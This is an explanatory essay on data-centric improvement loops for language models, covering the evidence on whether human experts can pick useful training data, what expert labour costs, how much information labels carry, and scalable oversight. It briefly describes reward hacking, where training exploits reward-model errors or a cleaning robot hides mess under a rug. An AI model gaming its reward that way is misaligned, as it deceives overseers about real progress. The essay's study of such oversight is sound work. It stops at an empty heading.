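# Human judgement as a limit on data-driven AI improvement, and oversight of models that outpace their checkers

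## What is a data-centric improvement loop, and what do people decide in it?

A data-centric improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which developers find what an AI model does badly, change the data it learns from, train it again and test whether the failures have gone. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) use the phrase in *RSIBench-Data* for work on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and ask whether AI agents could do that work. An agent here is a language model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results.

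People have steered these loops from the start. Some researchers now argue that people also slow them down, because expert labour is expensive and because a model learns less from human feedback once it performs about as well as the people who teach it. If people stopped checking, a loop might run faster and produce higher scores without the model really improving, and it is unclear whether anyone could tell.

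### How a language model learns

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens more probable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training an open family of models. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion more that concentrated on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything after them took about nine days.

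A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample requests. The training uses next-token prediction, as in pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT as the first step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask. They hired 40 contractors, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

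Comparing answers is usually quicker than writing them, and the rest of the method relied on comparison. Contract labellers ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a number, how much a labeller would like the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 with no human labels, and the training program adjusted its parameters towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method mostly captured the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not any broader set of human values. However, labellers who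 had supplied no training data preferred the new outputs about as often as those who had.

Some tasks can be checked without human judgement. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result directly. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a process in which the model samples several answers to a question. A verifier *V*, meaning whatever decides whether an output is right, gives each answer *a* the reward *r* = *V*(*a*), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The update then makes the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely.

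*What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on this kind of training, recommends using a checking program wherever one exists. The program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and flattery does not affect the result. A learned reward model only approximates human preference, so training can find answers that exploit its errors and raise the score without improving what it should measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. But many requests, such as one for a tactful letter of condolence, have no program that can check the answer.

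### One loop, step by step

In November 2026 a team at Alibaba described MNN-Pocket-0.3B, a model of 300 million parameters that is small enough to run on a phone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report*, ran its supervised fine-tuning as a loop, which they named the SFT Loop Engine. Small models are cheap to retrain, so they could afford many rounds. One agent coordinates the cycle and delegates part of it to three subagents:

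1. The main agent assembles the current mixture of training data, trains a version of the model on it and collects the evaluation results.
2. A subagent takes the failed answers, together with the record of how the model produced them, and assigns each failure to a category. The scheme has 1,511 fine categories, which sit under 154 broader ones and six families.
3. Another subagent totals the failures, compares them with statistics on past training data, and sets a quota of new examples for each category and language.
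4. The last subagent writes the examples, which makes them synthetic data, and does so without access to the original test questions. It then removes duplicates and screens for leakage, meaning training examples that give test items away.
5. The new data joins the mixture, and the main agent begins again.

Suppose the model keeps failing Chinese word problems about ratios. The loop would label the failures, find few such problems in the training data, add a few thousand new ones and retrain the model. The leakage screen matters because a model trained on the test questions will score well on them even if it has learned nothing else.

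It is hard to tell how much the loop helped. The loop supplied 116,600 of the about 3.16 million examples in the final mixture, or less than 4 per cent. The model averaged 35.79 on eleven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) after supervised fine-tuning, and 50.00 after a later stage in which it learned from four specialised teacher models. Neither score isolates the loop's effect, because Chen and colleagues report no version trained without the loop's examples. Their description of the loop also does not name the tests the failures came from.

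*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) includes the kind of comparison missing here, for a weakness in mathematics. The researchers grouped the model's errors by the operations each problem required, and concluded that the model struggled mainly with chaining operations into one derivation rather than with isolated arithmetic. They then drew more heavily on synthetic examples that matched this diagnosis, and tested the change in an experiment that varied nothing else. Afterwards, they rechecked the original categories to see whether the gains had come from the targeted operations.

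A controlled record of data changes still needs a fair final test. In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran 34 candidate rounds on a small model that handles images and text, starting from the same base model each time and varying the data. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 57.72 to 63.04. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, MMBench, which rose 18.43 points, while two others fell by about half a point each. The same five benchmarks guided the search and scored its result, so the gain measures how well the search did on its own targets. Showing that the model had improved more generally would require a held-out test, one that nobody designing or training the model has used.

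### Four levels of decision

A training decision is any choice that shapes what a model learns. There are four levels of training decision, and an argument about human judgement that holds at one level may fail at another.

| Level | What someone decides | InstructGPT (2022) | MNN-Pocket-0.3B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item or label | Is this answer good? Is this example right? | Contractors write and rank answers | Subagents sort failures and write examples |
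| Data strategy | Which sources, filters and proportions? | Researchers select prompts, at most 200 per user | Subagents set quotas on top of open-source datasets that the team curated |
| Test of success | What counts as improvement? | Labellers' ratings on prompts from new customers, plus public datasets | Eleven benchmarks, one of them the team's own Chinese translation |
| Goal | What is the model for? | Helpful, honest and harmless answers | Chinese and English on a phone, within 300 MB of memory and at 200 tokens a second |

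In the MNN-Pocket loop, the agents worked on items and on part of the data strategy, but people had already decided a good deal before any agent began. Of the model sizes the team tried, 300 million parameters was the largest that met both the memory limit and the speed target, so the goal determined the size of the model the loop would improve.

Meng and colleagues' benchmark explicitly separates the agent's decisions from people's. In round *t*, an agent studies the evidence and its own past attempts, then submits training data *D*ₜ and a few permitted settings *c*ₜ. A fixed procedure then trains a new model, *M*ₜ = Train(*M*₀, *D*ₜ; *c*ₜ), always from the same base model *M*₀. The agent may choose sources, filters, the mixture, the order of difficulty and when to stop. It may not alter the verifier or the scoring rule, or train on protected test material. This setup makes it possible to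 trace a good or bad result to the agent's data strategy. The separation is much less clear in MM-DataLoop, where researchers' decisions, benchmark scores and a language model's proposals jointly shaped the recipes. The results do not show how much the researchers contributed.

Decisions at one level also affect the others. InstructGPT's rankings were judgements about single answers, but the reward model turned them into the standard for all later training, so any bias that most labellers shared would have become part of that standard. Mistakes at higher levels also tend to do more damage. One wrong label among thousands may do little harm, but a flawed test misdirects every data decision based on it, and people may be slow to notice because they would use that same test to check for problems.

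### From designing models to choosing data

Researchers long gave data strategy less attention than model design. In Stanford HAI's workshop report *Data-Centric AI* (2022), James Zou called making good datasets "an artisanal process" and hoped to turn it into an engineering discipline. He listed questions that developers must answer, including which data to use and how much, whether the data measure the thing of interest or only a stand-in for it, how to clean and label them, which subsets are most useful, and how to divide them between training and testing. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and Yang, 2023) reported that attention had gradually shifted from model design to the quality and quantity of data. The shift came later to automated research, and *DataMaster* (2026) still describes autonomous machine-learning systems as largely model-centric.

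Meanwhile, models began to make some of the choices that people used to make. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), describes this change in the collection of web text. Early pipelines relied on rules that people wrote by hand, such as lists of blocked addresses or a minimum number of sentences per page. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, a later collection, had a language model rate pages for educational value and trained a filter on the ratings. Craw4LLM used a model's scores at an earlier stage, to choose which pages to fetch. It visited 21 per cent of the pages and achieved over 95 per cent of the performance that an ideal selection would have given.

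Feedback has also shifted from people to models. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a progression from human feedback to feedback from AI models, then to models that generate solutions, keep the good ones and retrain on them, and most recently to models that act as data engineers, collecting, writing, filtering and mixing training data.

### The argument for taking people out of the loop

Yang and colleagues want this development to go much further, for two reasons. The first is that experts are limited in number, their labels are expensive, and the cost of each addition to a large labelled dataset climbs quickly. The second reason they give is that as a model approaches or passes human level in some domain, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it. This might happen with preference rankings. If labellers cannot distinguish a good proof from a slightly better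 one, their rankings of the two are close to random, and a model can learn little or nothing from them.

Their remedy is self-improvement, which they define as a model's repeated enhancement of its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The model gathers or writes data, selects from it, trains on the selection and refines its answers at the time of use, while an automated evaluation layer monitors the whole process. They use "self" loosely, since separate teacher models, verifiers and reward models may all take part. In their account, people only bootstrap the system, after which the loop must run automatically.

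The two reasons are independent, since an expensive expert can still be worth listening to and a cheap crowd may never have had much to teach. Both apply mainly to labels and data curation, the lower half of the ladder, but the proposal also covers the test of success. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and that human evaluation does not scale, so automated systems should do the evaluating as well. Someone would still have to pick the first verifiers and say what the system was for. The proposal is best read as a hypothesis that could turn out true for labels but false for tests or goals.

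### Scalable oversight

Another response to the same shortages is to keep people in charge and extend what their judgement can cover. Researchers call this scalable oversight and have defined it in two ways.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes cases where the designer can recognise good behaviour, but checking for it takes too long to do often enough. For example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a phone that somebody may have lost. The best check would be for the user to spend a few hours examining the result. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding the mess under a rug. One remedy the paper discusses is to show the robot its true reward on only a small share of its attempts, and have it learn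 which of the more readily available signals predict that reward and when.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision may consist of labels, rewards or critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Giving people more time would not be enough, because they may still lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. To study this problem before such systems existed, Bowman and colleagues adopted an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts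 judge how well they did only at the end.

The 2016 definition addresses the scarcity of experts and the 2022 definition addresses uninformative feedback, so a method that solves one problem may not solve the other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions and reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier lab (one of the companies building the most capable models) using such oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known work on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

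## Can people tell which data will improve a model?

The case for taking people out of the loop also rests on the claim that bias leads them to pick the wrong data. "Bias" can mean at least four things here, which differ in how much harm they do and whether they can be fixed.

The mildest problem is that annotators disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on monitoring and paying the people who compare models' answers, points out that annotators have different preferences. A minority label therefore need not be a mistake. Where a right answer does exist and annotators err independently, pooling their labels reduces the random errors. If each of three annotators is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, because 3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³ ≈ 0.90.

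Pooling people's judgements does not remove systematic errors, which everyone makes in the same direction. Social and cultural biases can cause such errors. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that filters trained to distinguish curated text, such as Wikipedia, from noisy web pages may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language. Pooling the choices of people who all picked Wikipedia as their standard would produce the same filter.

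People may also favour text that reads well, as automated filters do. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content. Three filters that score pages for educational value all rated the new versions higher. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5. Depending on the filter, roughly 5 to 7 per cent of pages rose from a score of 2 or less to pass a cut-off of 3. Master's students then rated 100 documents by the same written criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below a language model's. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most with rewriting, and they trained no model on either set of ratings, so it is unclear which ratings better predicted usefulness.

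The last kind of bias is confusing what is good for a reader with what is useful for training. A reader wants a page that is accurate, clear and interesting. A page is useful for training if adding it makes the model better at something, given everything else in the training set. An excellent encyclopaedia article may add almost nothing to a collection that already has thousands like it. If annotators make this mistake, better instructions and larger panels will not help much, because the annotators are judging how good a page is for a reader rather than how much it would improve the model.

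### Sixteen experts and 499 documents

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise useful documents. Its benchmark supplies a huge pool of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It fixes the training recipe, as Meng and colleagues do, so differences in scores come mainly from the choice of data.

Sixteen AI graduate students and professors volunteered to judge 499 documents, drawn at random after rule-based cleaning and the removal of duplicates. Three people rated each document good or bad for training a language model, and the majority decided. Annotators could look up the tests that the model would face. They were told to consider whether a document would help with open-ended requests, such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. The instructions included a recipe for five-spice noodles as an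 example of a good document and the schedule of a telephone prayer line as a bad one. Pairs of annotators agreed 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. All three annotators agreed on 281 documents.

A set of 499 documents is far too small to train on, so Li and colleagues used the verdicts to compare automatic filters. A filter scores every document, and the model trains on the highest-scoring ones, here about the top 15 per cent. The researchers could then test whether the filters that agreed best with people also produced the best models.

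They measured agreement with ROC-AUC. Pick one document that people called good and one that they called bad, both at random. ROC-AUC is the probability that the filter gives the good one the higher score:

ROC-AUC = P(*s*(good) > *s*(bad))

A filter that scores documents at random gets 50 per cent, and one that always puts the good document first gets 100 per cent. The researchers measured the trained models with CORE, an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

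AskLLM, which prompts a language model to classify documents as helpful or not, agreed most closely with the annotators. Its ROC-AUC was about 82 per cent, and the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on CORE. Several filters built with fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, agreed with people less but produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst fastText filters both had a ROC-AUC of about 73 per cent, so agreement with people did not distinguish them. On individual tests, closer agreement went with somewhat higher scores on StrategyQA and with lower scores on SQuAD, two sets of questions, but accounted for less than 30 per cent of the variation in each. Most other tests showed no pattern.

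This is good evidence that agreement with experts is a poor way to choose between filters that already work, but much weaker evidence that expert judgement is worthless. In a separate comparison at the same scale, AskLLM's selection scored 28.6 and the pool without any learned quality filter scored 27.5, so a filter that judged roughly as people do still helped a little. The yes-or-no verdicts also could not rank documents within the "good" group, which a filter that keeps only 15 per cent of the pool may need to do. The models had 1.4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly explore how much scores vary between training runs. They suspect that human curators choose too narrow a range of documents, but they did not test this.

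Another experiment in *DataComp-LM* casts, if anything, more doubt on expert intuition. A fastText filter learns from examples of good text, which conventionally come from a respected source. With models of about 7 billion parameters, training the filter on Wikipedia led to a CORE score of 35.7, and training it on the mixture behind GPT-3's filter (Wikipedia, books and web pages that people had shared) led to 37.5. The highest score, 41.0, came from training it on a set of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. People contributed to this result, since the researchers thought of trying the forum and its readers voted for the posts, but they could not have known in advance that this filter would do best.

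The researchers also tried adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources directly to the training data. This raised the score of a model trained on C4, an older web collection, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on their own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.9. The value of the same sources therefore depended on the rest of the training set, which an annotator reading one document doesn't see.

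### Measuring usefulness

The direct way to find out whether data helps is to train one model with it and one without it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on different datasets and kept everything else the same. The comparison took 184 billion tokens of training. Smaller models need less compute, and their results often predict those of larger models fairly well. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, the scores of models with 400 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with about 3 billion. But even with small models, nobody can run a separate experiment for each of a hundred million documents.

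Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, estimated the effects of individual documents instead. Let *L*(*S*) be the average error, on some chosen target tasks, of a model trained on a set *S*. The best set of *k* examples is the one with the lowest error:

*S*\* = arg min *L*(*S*), over all sets *S* of size *k*

Their pool held about 217 million passages, so trying every set was out of the question. They approximated *L* with a datamodel, a formula that predicts how a trained model will perform from the list of examples it trained on. Theirs was a simple sum, in which each example *i* has a weight *θᵢ*, its estimated effect on the error:

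*L*(*S*) ≈ Σ *θᵢ*, summed over the examples in *S*

The method has four steps:

1. People choose the target tasks and set aside some sample questions from them.
2. The researchers train a few small models, four in this case, and compute each passage's gradient, which is the direction in which learning from that passage would push the parameters.
3. They use the gradients to estimate how much each passage raises or lowers the error on each sample question, and average over the questions to get *θᵢ*.
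4. They keep the *k* passages with the lowest weights and train the real model on them.

If three passages had weights of −0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 and there was room for two, the method would keep the first and third without anyone having to judge whether any of the three is well written.

The sum treats each passage's effect as fixed, whatever else is in the set. Two copies of a helpful page would both get full credit, although the second adds little, and the mixing experiment in *DataComp-LM* clearly shows that the value of data can depend on what it is mixed with. The approximation still worked well. Engstrom and colleagues selected data for three tasks (reading comprehension, general knowledge and passage completion), then tested on 15 benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the selected data matched a larger model trained on random data with twice as much computation. Two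 standard filters, which looked for text resembling Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

Hardly anyone would call the selected passages high quality. For SQuAD, a reading test that uses excerpts from Wikipedia, they included a rambling advertisement for leather sofas that included a question to the reader, and a garbled dictionary entry for "adventurer". The passages selected for other targets often looked like nonsense. The passages that the method ranked as most harmful for SQuAD often contained questions and answers, so a sensible annotator might well have kept them, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on random text.

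The gains were uneven. Accuracy on NewsQA, a test of reading news articles, rose from 7.5 per cent with random data to 15.6, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 44.9 to 42.3. When the researchers selected data to improve only passage completion, the model's general knowledge was worse than with random data. The method measures how useful data is for particular tasks that people chose.

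Some teams use both human checks and estimates of how the data affects the model. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring in African languages, had native speakers, who can catch incorrect sentences, check 100 random samples in each language. It separately computed influence scores, which estimate whether each training example helps or harms the model's predictions. These scores can flag examples that are correct but still harmful.

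### Later tests of filters and quality ratings

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, disagree with part of the *DsDm* result. They used a classifier to select web text that resembled a trusted "high-quality" set, then trained models of 350 million parameters on it. For most trusted sets, stricter filtering improved the models' results on school science questions. Engstrom and colleagues had found no such benefit in *DsDm*. The two studies used different web pools and trusted sets, and the results in *DataComp-LM* suggest that the choice of trusted set matters a great deal.

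Yet their main finding undercuts human standards in another way. Training on the filtered web text could give a better model than training on the trusted set itself, even when the trusted set was large enough to train on. They explain this by what the classifier actually computes. An ideal classifier ranks each document *x* by a ratio:

*r*(*x*) = *p*(*x* in the trusted set) / *p*(*x* in the web pool)

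Suppose one type of page makes up 10 per cent of both the trusted set and the web pool, and another makes up 5 per cent of the trusted set but only 0.5 per cent of the web pool. The first type has a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 10, so the filter ranks the second higher even though it is less typical of what people approved. The filter favours pages that differ from ordinary web text, so it also passes over the parts of the trusted set that resemble the web's noise. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter's "quality" is closer to similarity of style or subject.

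Broad human judgements have held up better. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model for phones. Researchers sorted its text by a language model's ratings of educational value, and the model trained on rejected text did worst. *Judging Quality Across Languages*, by Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), used human ratings as the reference. Fifteen annotators rated 511 documents for educational value from 0 to 5. Some had misunderstood the task in a pilot without training, despite written guidelines, so the team trained the rest before the main study. A majority then agreed on 78.5 per cent of documents. The researchers picked the language models whose rankings best matched the human ones and trained small classifiers that need little compute to copy them.

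They then trained models of 2 billion parameters in 13 languages. Compared with rule-based filtering, the stricter of two cut-offs raised final benchmark scores by 7.2 per cent while keeping 15.8 per cent fewer tokens. The looser one raised scores by 4.6 per cent while keeping 4.8 per cent more tokens. These results are consistent with the annotator study in *DataComp-LM*, because Ali and colleagues compared their filter with hand-written rules, while Li and colleagues compared learned filters with one another. Human ratings may well be good enough to build a filter that beats crude rules, but not precise enough to identify the best of several good filters.

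Even when judges agree about the quality of data, they can be wrong about its usefulness. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), six experts and four language models gave the same ranking to four versions of a text collection made from recorded speech. A question-answering system was no more accurate when it looked up passages in the higher-ranked versions. The experiment involved no training, so it applies to training data only by analogy.

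### Forecasting the result of an experiment

People who choose data are forecasting its effect, and several studies have tested forecasts directly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 researchers on pairs of published ideas in language processing, asking which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people with relevant experience judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, which looks like another case of the preference for polish.

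The model's lead was only 29 correct answers to 22, out of 45 pairs. The best expert on each topic, whom the researchers identified after seeing the results, would have scored 60 per cent. The ideas covered many kinds of research, such as reasoning methods and the handling of long texts, and the study did not test data choices separately. The result is consistent with the findings on documents, but such a small study is weak support for a general claim.

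Without extra training, models at the time were no better than the experts; GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent. Newer models can predict some results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect scores in eight data-science competitions. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). The researchers calculated that running only its top-ranked idea would capture √0.49, or 70 per cent, of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large effects.

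In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from AI research tasks, giving the models the earlier results from each run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the score would not change and the unavoidable error from random variation between runs. Neither study asked people to make the same predictions, so the evidence that models forecast better than experts still comes mostly from those 45 pairs. Jaffe and Sherburn did notice a human strength in the benchmark's main task, where people and models designed the experiments. In the best human runs, people first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. One leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

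Practice may explain part of the difference between the people and the trained models, since few researchers ever get a thousand scored forecasts to learn from. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on past outcomes raised a small model's accuracy from 20 to 77 per cent. The starting score is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, so the rise overstates how much better it became at forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that logs of fewer than a thousand training runs were enough to train a model of 2 billion parameters to match Claude Opus 5 at predicting how a run's error would fall over time.

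### Demonstrations, labels and tasks

Most of the evidence against human judgement concerns pretraining text, where the link between a document and a model's later abilities is indirect. For fine-tuning, by contrast, annotators write demonstrations of the answers the model should learn to produce, so an answer that is good for the reader is usually also useful for training. This is probably why small hand-made sets work well for teaching style and format. InstructGPT's demonstrations, for example, were tiny in volume compared with its pretraining text. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that a small, carefully curated dataset can give a model abilities that rival those from much larger, noisier ones. The advantage holds only as long as people can recognise a good answer, and a fluent but wrong answer does proportionally more damage in a small set.

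There is little evidence on this question for preference labels, such as the rankings used to train InstructGPT. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes the relationship between label quality and the quality of the finished model as unclear. Companies pool the labels of many annotators and often add labels from AI systems, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a good or bad result to one person's work. A fair test would train separate models on different annotators' labels and compare the models, much as Li and colleagues did with filters.

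Human judgement also enters the automated filters through written criteria. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores text on eleven dimensions that its researchers drew up, covering language, knowledge, difficulty and factual content. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), the researchers prompt a model to describe the ideal training data for a benchmark and then to rate documents from "Great" to "Useless" for that purpose. These prompts at least target usefulness for a task instead of quality in general. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, proposed choosing a filter's examples of good text by whether training on them improves a model. People can still suggest the candidates, but the choice between them depends on the results of a training run.

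Task design is harder to automate. Engstrom and colleagues could measure which passages helped with reading comprehension and which helped with passage completion, but they found that selecting data for one task could make the model worse at something else. A datamodel can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the answer depends on what the model is for.

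## Does human supervision run out as models get better?

Human supervision could run out in three ways as models improve. Expert work could become too expensive, there could be too few experts, or each judgement could give the model less information. Expert work is expensive, but AI companies can evidently afford it, and they are buying more of it. The loss of information is more serious, and it depends at least as much on which mistakes people make as on how many.

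### What expert data costs

AI companies hire outside experts through platforms such as Mercor and Surge AI. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the pay these platforms advertise. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. For law, medicine and finance, medians ranged from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

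A single demonstration can take a long time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. At $90 an hour, a four-hour task would cost $360 in wages before anyone reviewed it.

Companies also pay for training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model practises tasks and a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. They report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize,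 which builds environments, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that companies should pay more per task, because training on bad ones wastes expensive computation. Mechanize has an interest in higher prices, but the reasoning is sound. It estimates, in a figure Barber and Denain cite, that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, twelve times the price of a $200 task.

Total spending on data is still small compared with spending on computation. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts payments to outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, while Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By contrast, ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* uses sales figures from 2025 to estimate that human data for the stages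 after pretraining cost more than the computation. The answer depends partly on what counts as computation. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computation for research and training and another $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Either way, cost is a poor reason to stop consulting experts, even though it is a good reason not to have them label everything.

### Are there enough experts?

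Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts and that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in both claims. By Mercor's own count, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week.

Mercor's sales suggest that demand for human expertise is growing. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report that Mercor took in $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so companies with some of the most capable models evidently still find human expertise worth buying.

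The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it harder to manage experts than to find them. One founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up, and a researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models to do the work.

As models improve, their training tasks also become too easy, and somebody has to write harder ones. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passed it about 70 per cent of the time.

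However, the number of human judgements doesn't have to grow with the number of answers. An expert can write a test or a list of criteria once, and a grader can apply it to every attempt. This saves a lot of labour, but one mistake in the criteria affects every attempt.

### How much information a label carries

Suppose a labeller answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof is valid, and that both answers are equally likely to be correct. If each label is right with probability *p* and the errors are random, the label carries this much information about the true answer, in bits:

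*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The information in a label ranges from zero bits for a coin toss to one bit for a perfect label. A label that is right 90 per cent of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.03. In theory, then, it takes roughly 18 of the 60 per cent labels to supply as much information as one 90 per cent label. Simple majority voting is less efficient, and needs about 40 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

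The information in a label falls much faster than the labeller's accuracy, so labels lose most of their value well before labellers are only guessing. An expert can therefore be the cheaper source of information. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time charged $300 an hour, and a labeller who is right 60 per cent of the time charged $24 and worked at the same speed, the expert would cost 12.5 times as much but supply 18 times the information.

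A simple formula explains why pooling labels doesn't remove systematic errors. Suppose *n* people estimate a document's quality as a number. Their estimates all lean away from the truth by the same amount, *b*, and also scatter independently with variance *σ*². The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Adding people shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first.

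The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose the members of two panels are each right 60 per cent of the time. In the first panel, errors are independent, so the majority verdict is almost always right if the panel is large enough. In the second, a shared misconception makes every member wrong on one question in five, and on the rest each member is independently right 75 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). The second panel's majority can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many people join, and if the panel is large, almost all its unanimous verdicts will be wrong.

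### When the model is more accurate than the labeller

Now suppose that a labeller is right 90 per cent of the time and a model 95 per cent, again with independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

The model and the labeller disagree on 14 per cent of items, and the labeller is wrong on about 68 per cent of those (0.095/0.14). If the model learned to copy the labeller every time, it would gain more errors than it lost, although a strong model can sometimes learn the right answers despite random errors in weak labels.

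The labeller is still useful here. The model is wrong on 5 per cent of all items but on 32 per cent of those where it and the labeller disagree. These disputed items make up 14 per cent of the total and contain nine-tenths of the model's errors, so a better judge could find most of the errors by checking only them. The remaining errors, on 0.5 per cent of items, are harder to find because the labeller gives the same wrong answer as the model and no disagreement flags them.

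The labeller's value depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the model's. If the model made mistakes only on questions that the labeller also got wrong, the two would disagree on 5 per cent of items, and the labeller would be wrong on all of them. A less accurate labeller who makes different mistakes could be more helpful. Shared errors are a concern for language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up common human mistakes.

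### Errors in expert-made tests

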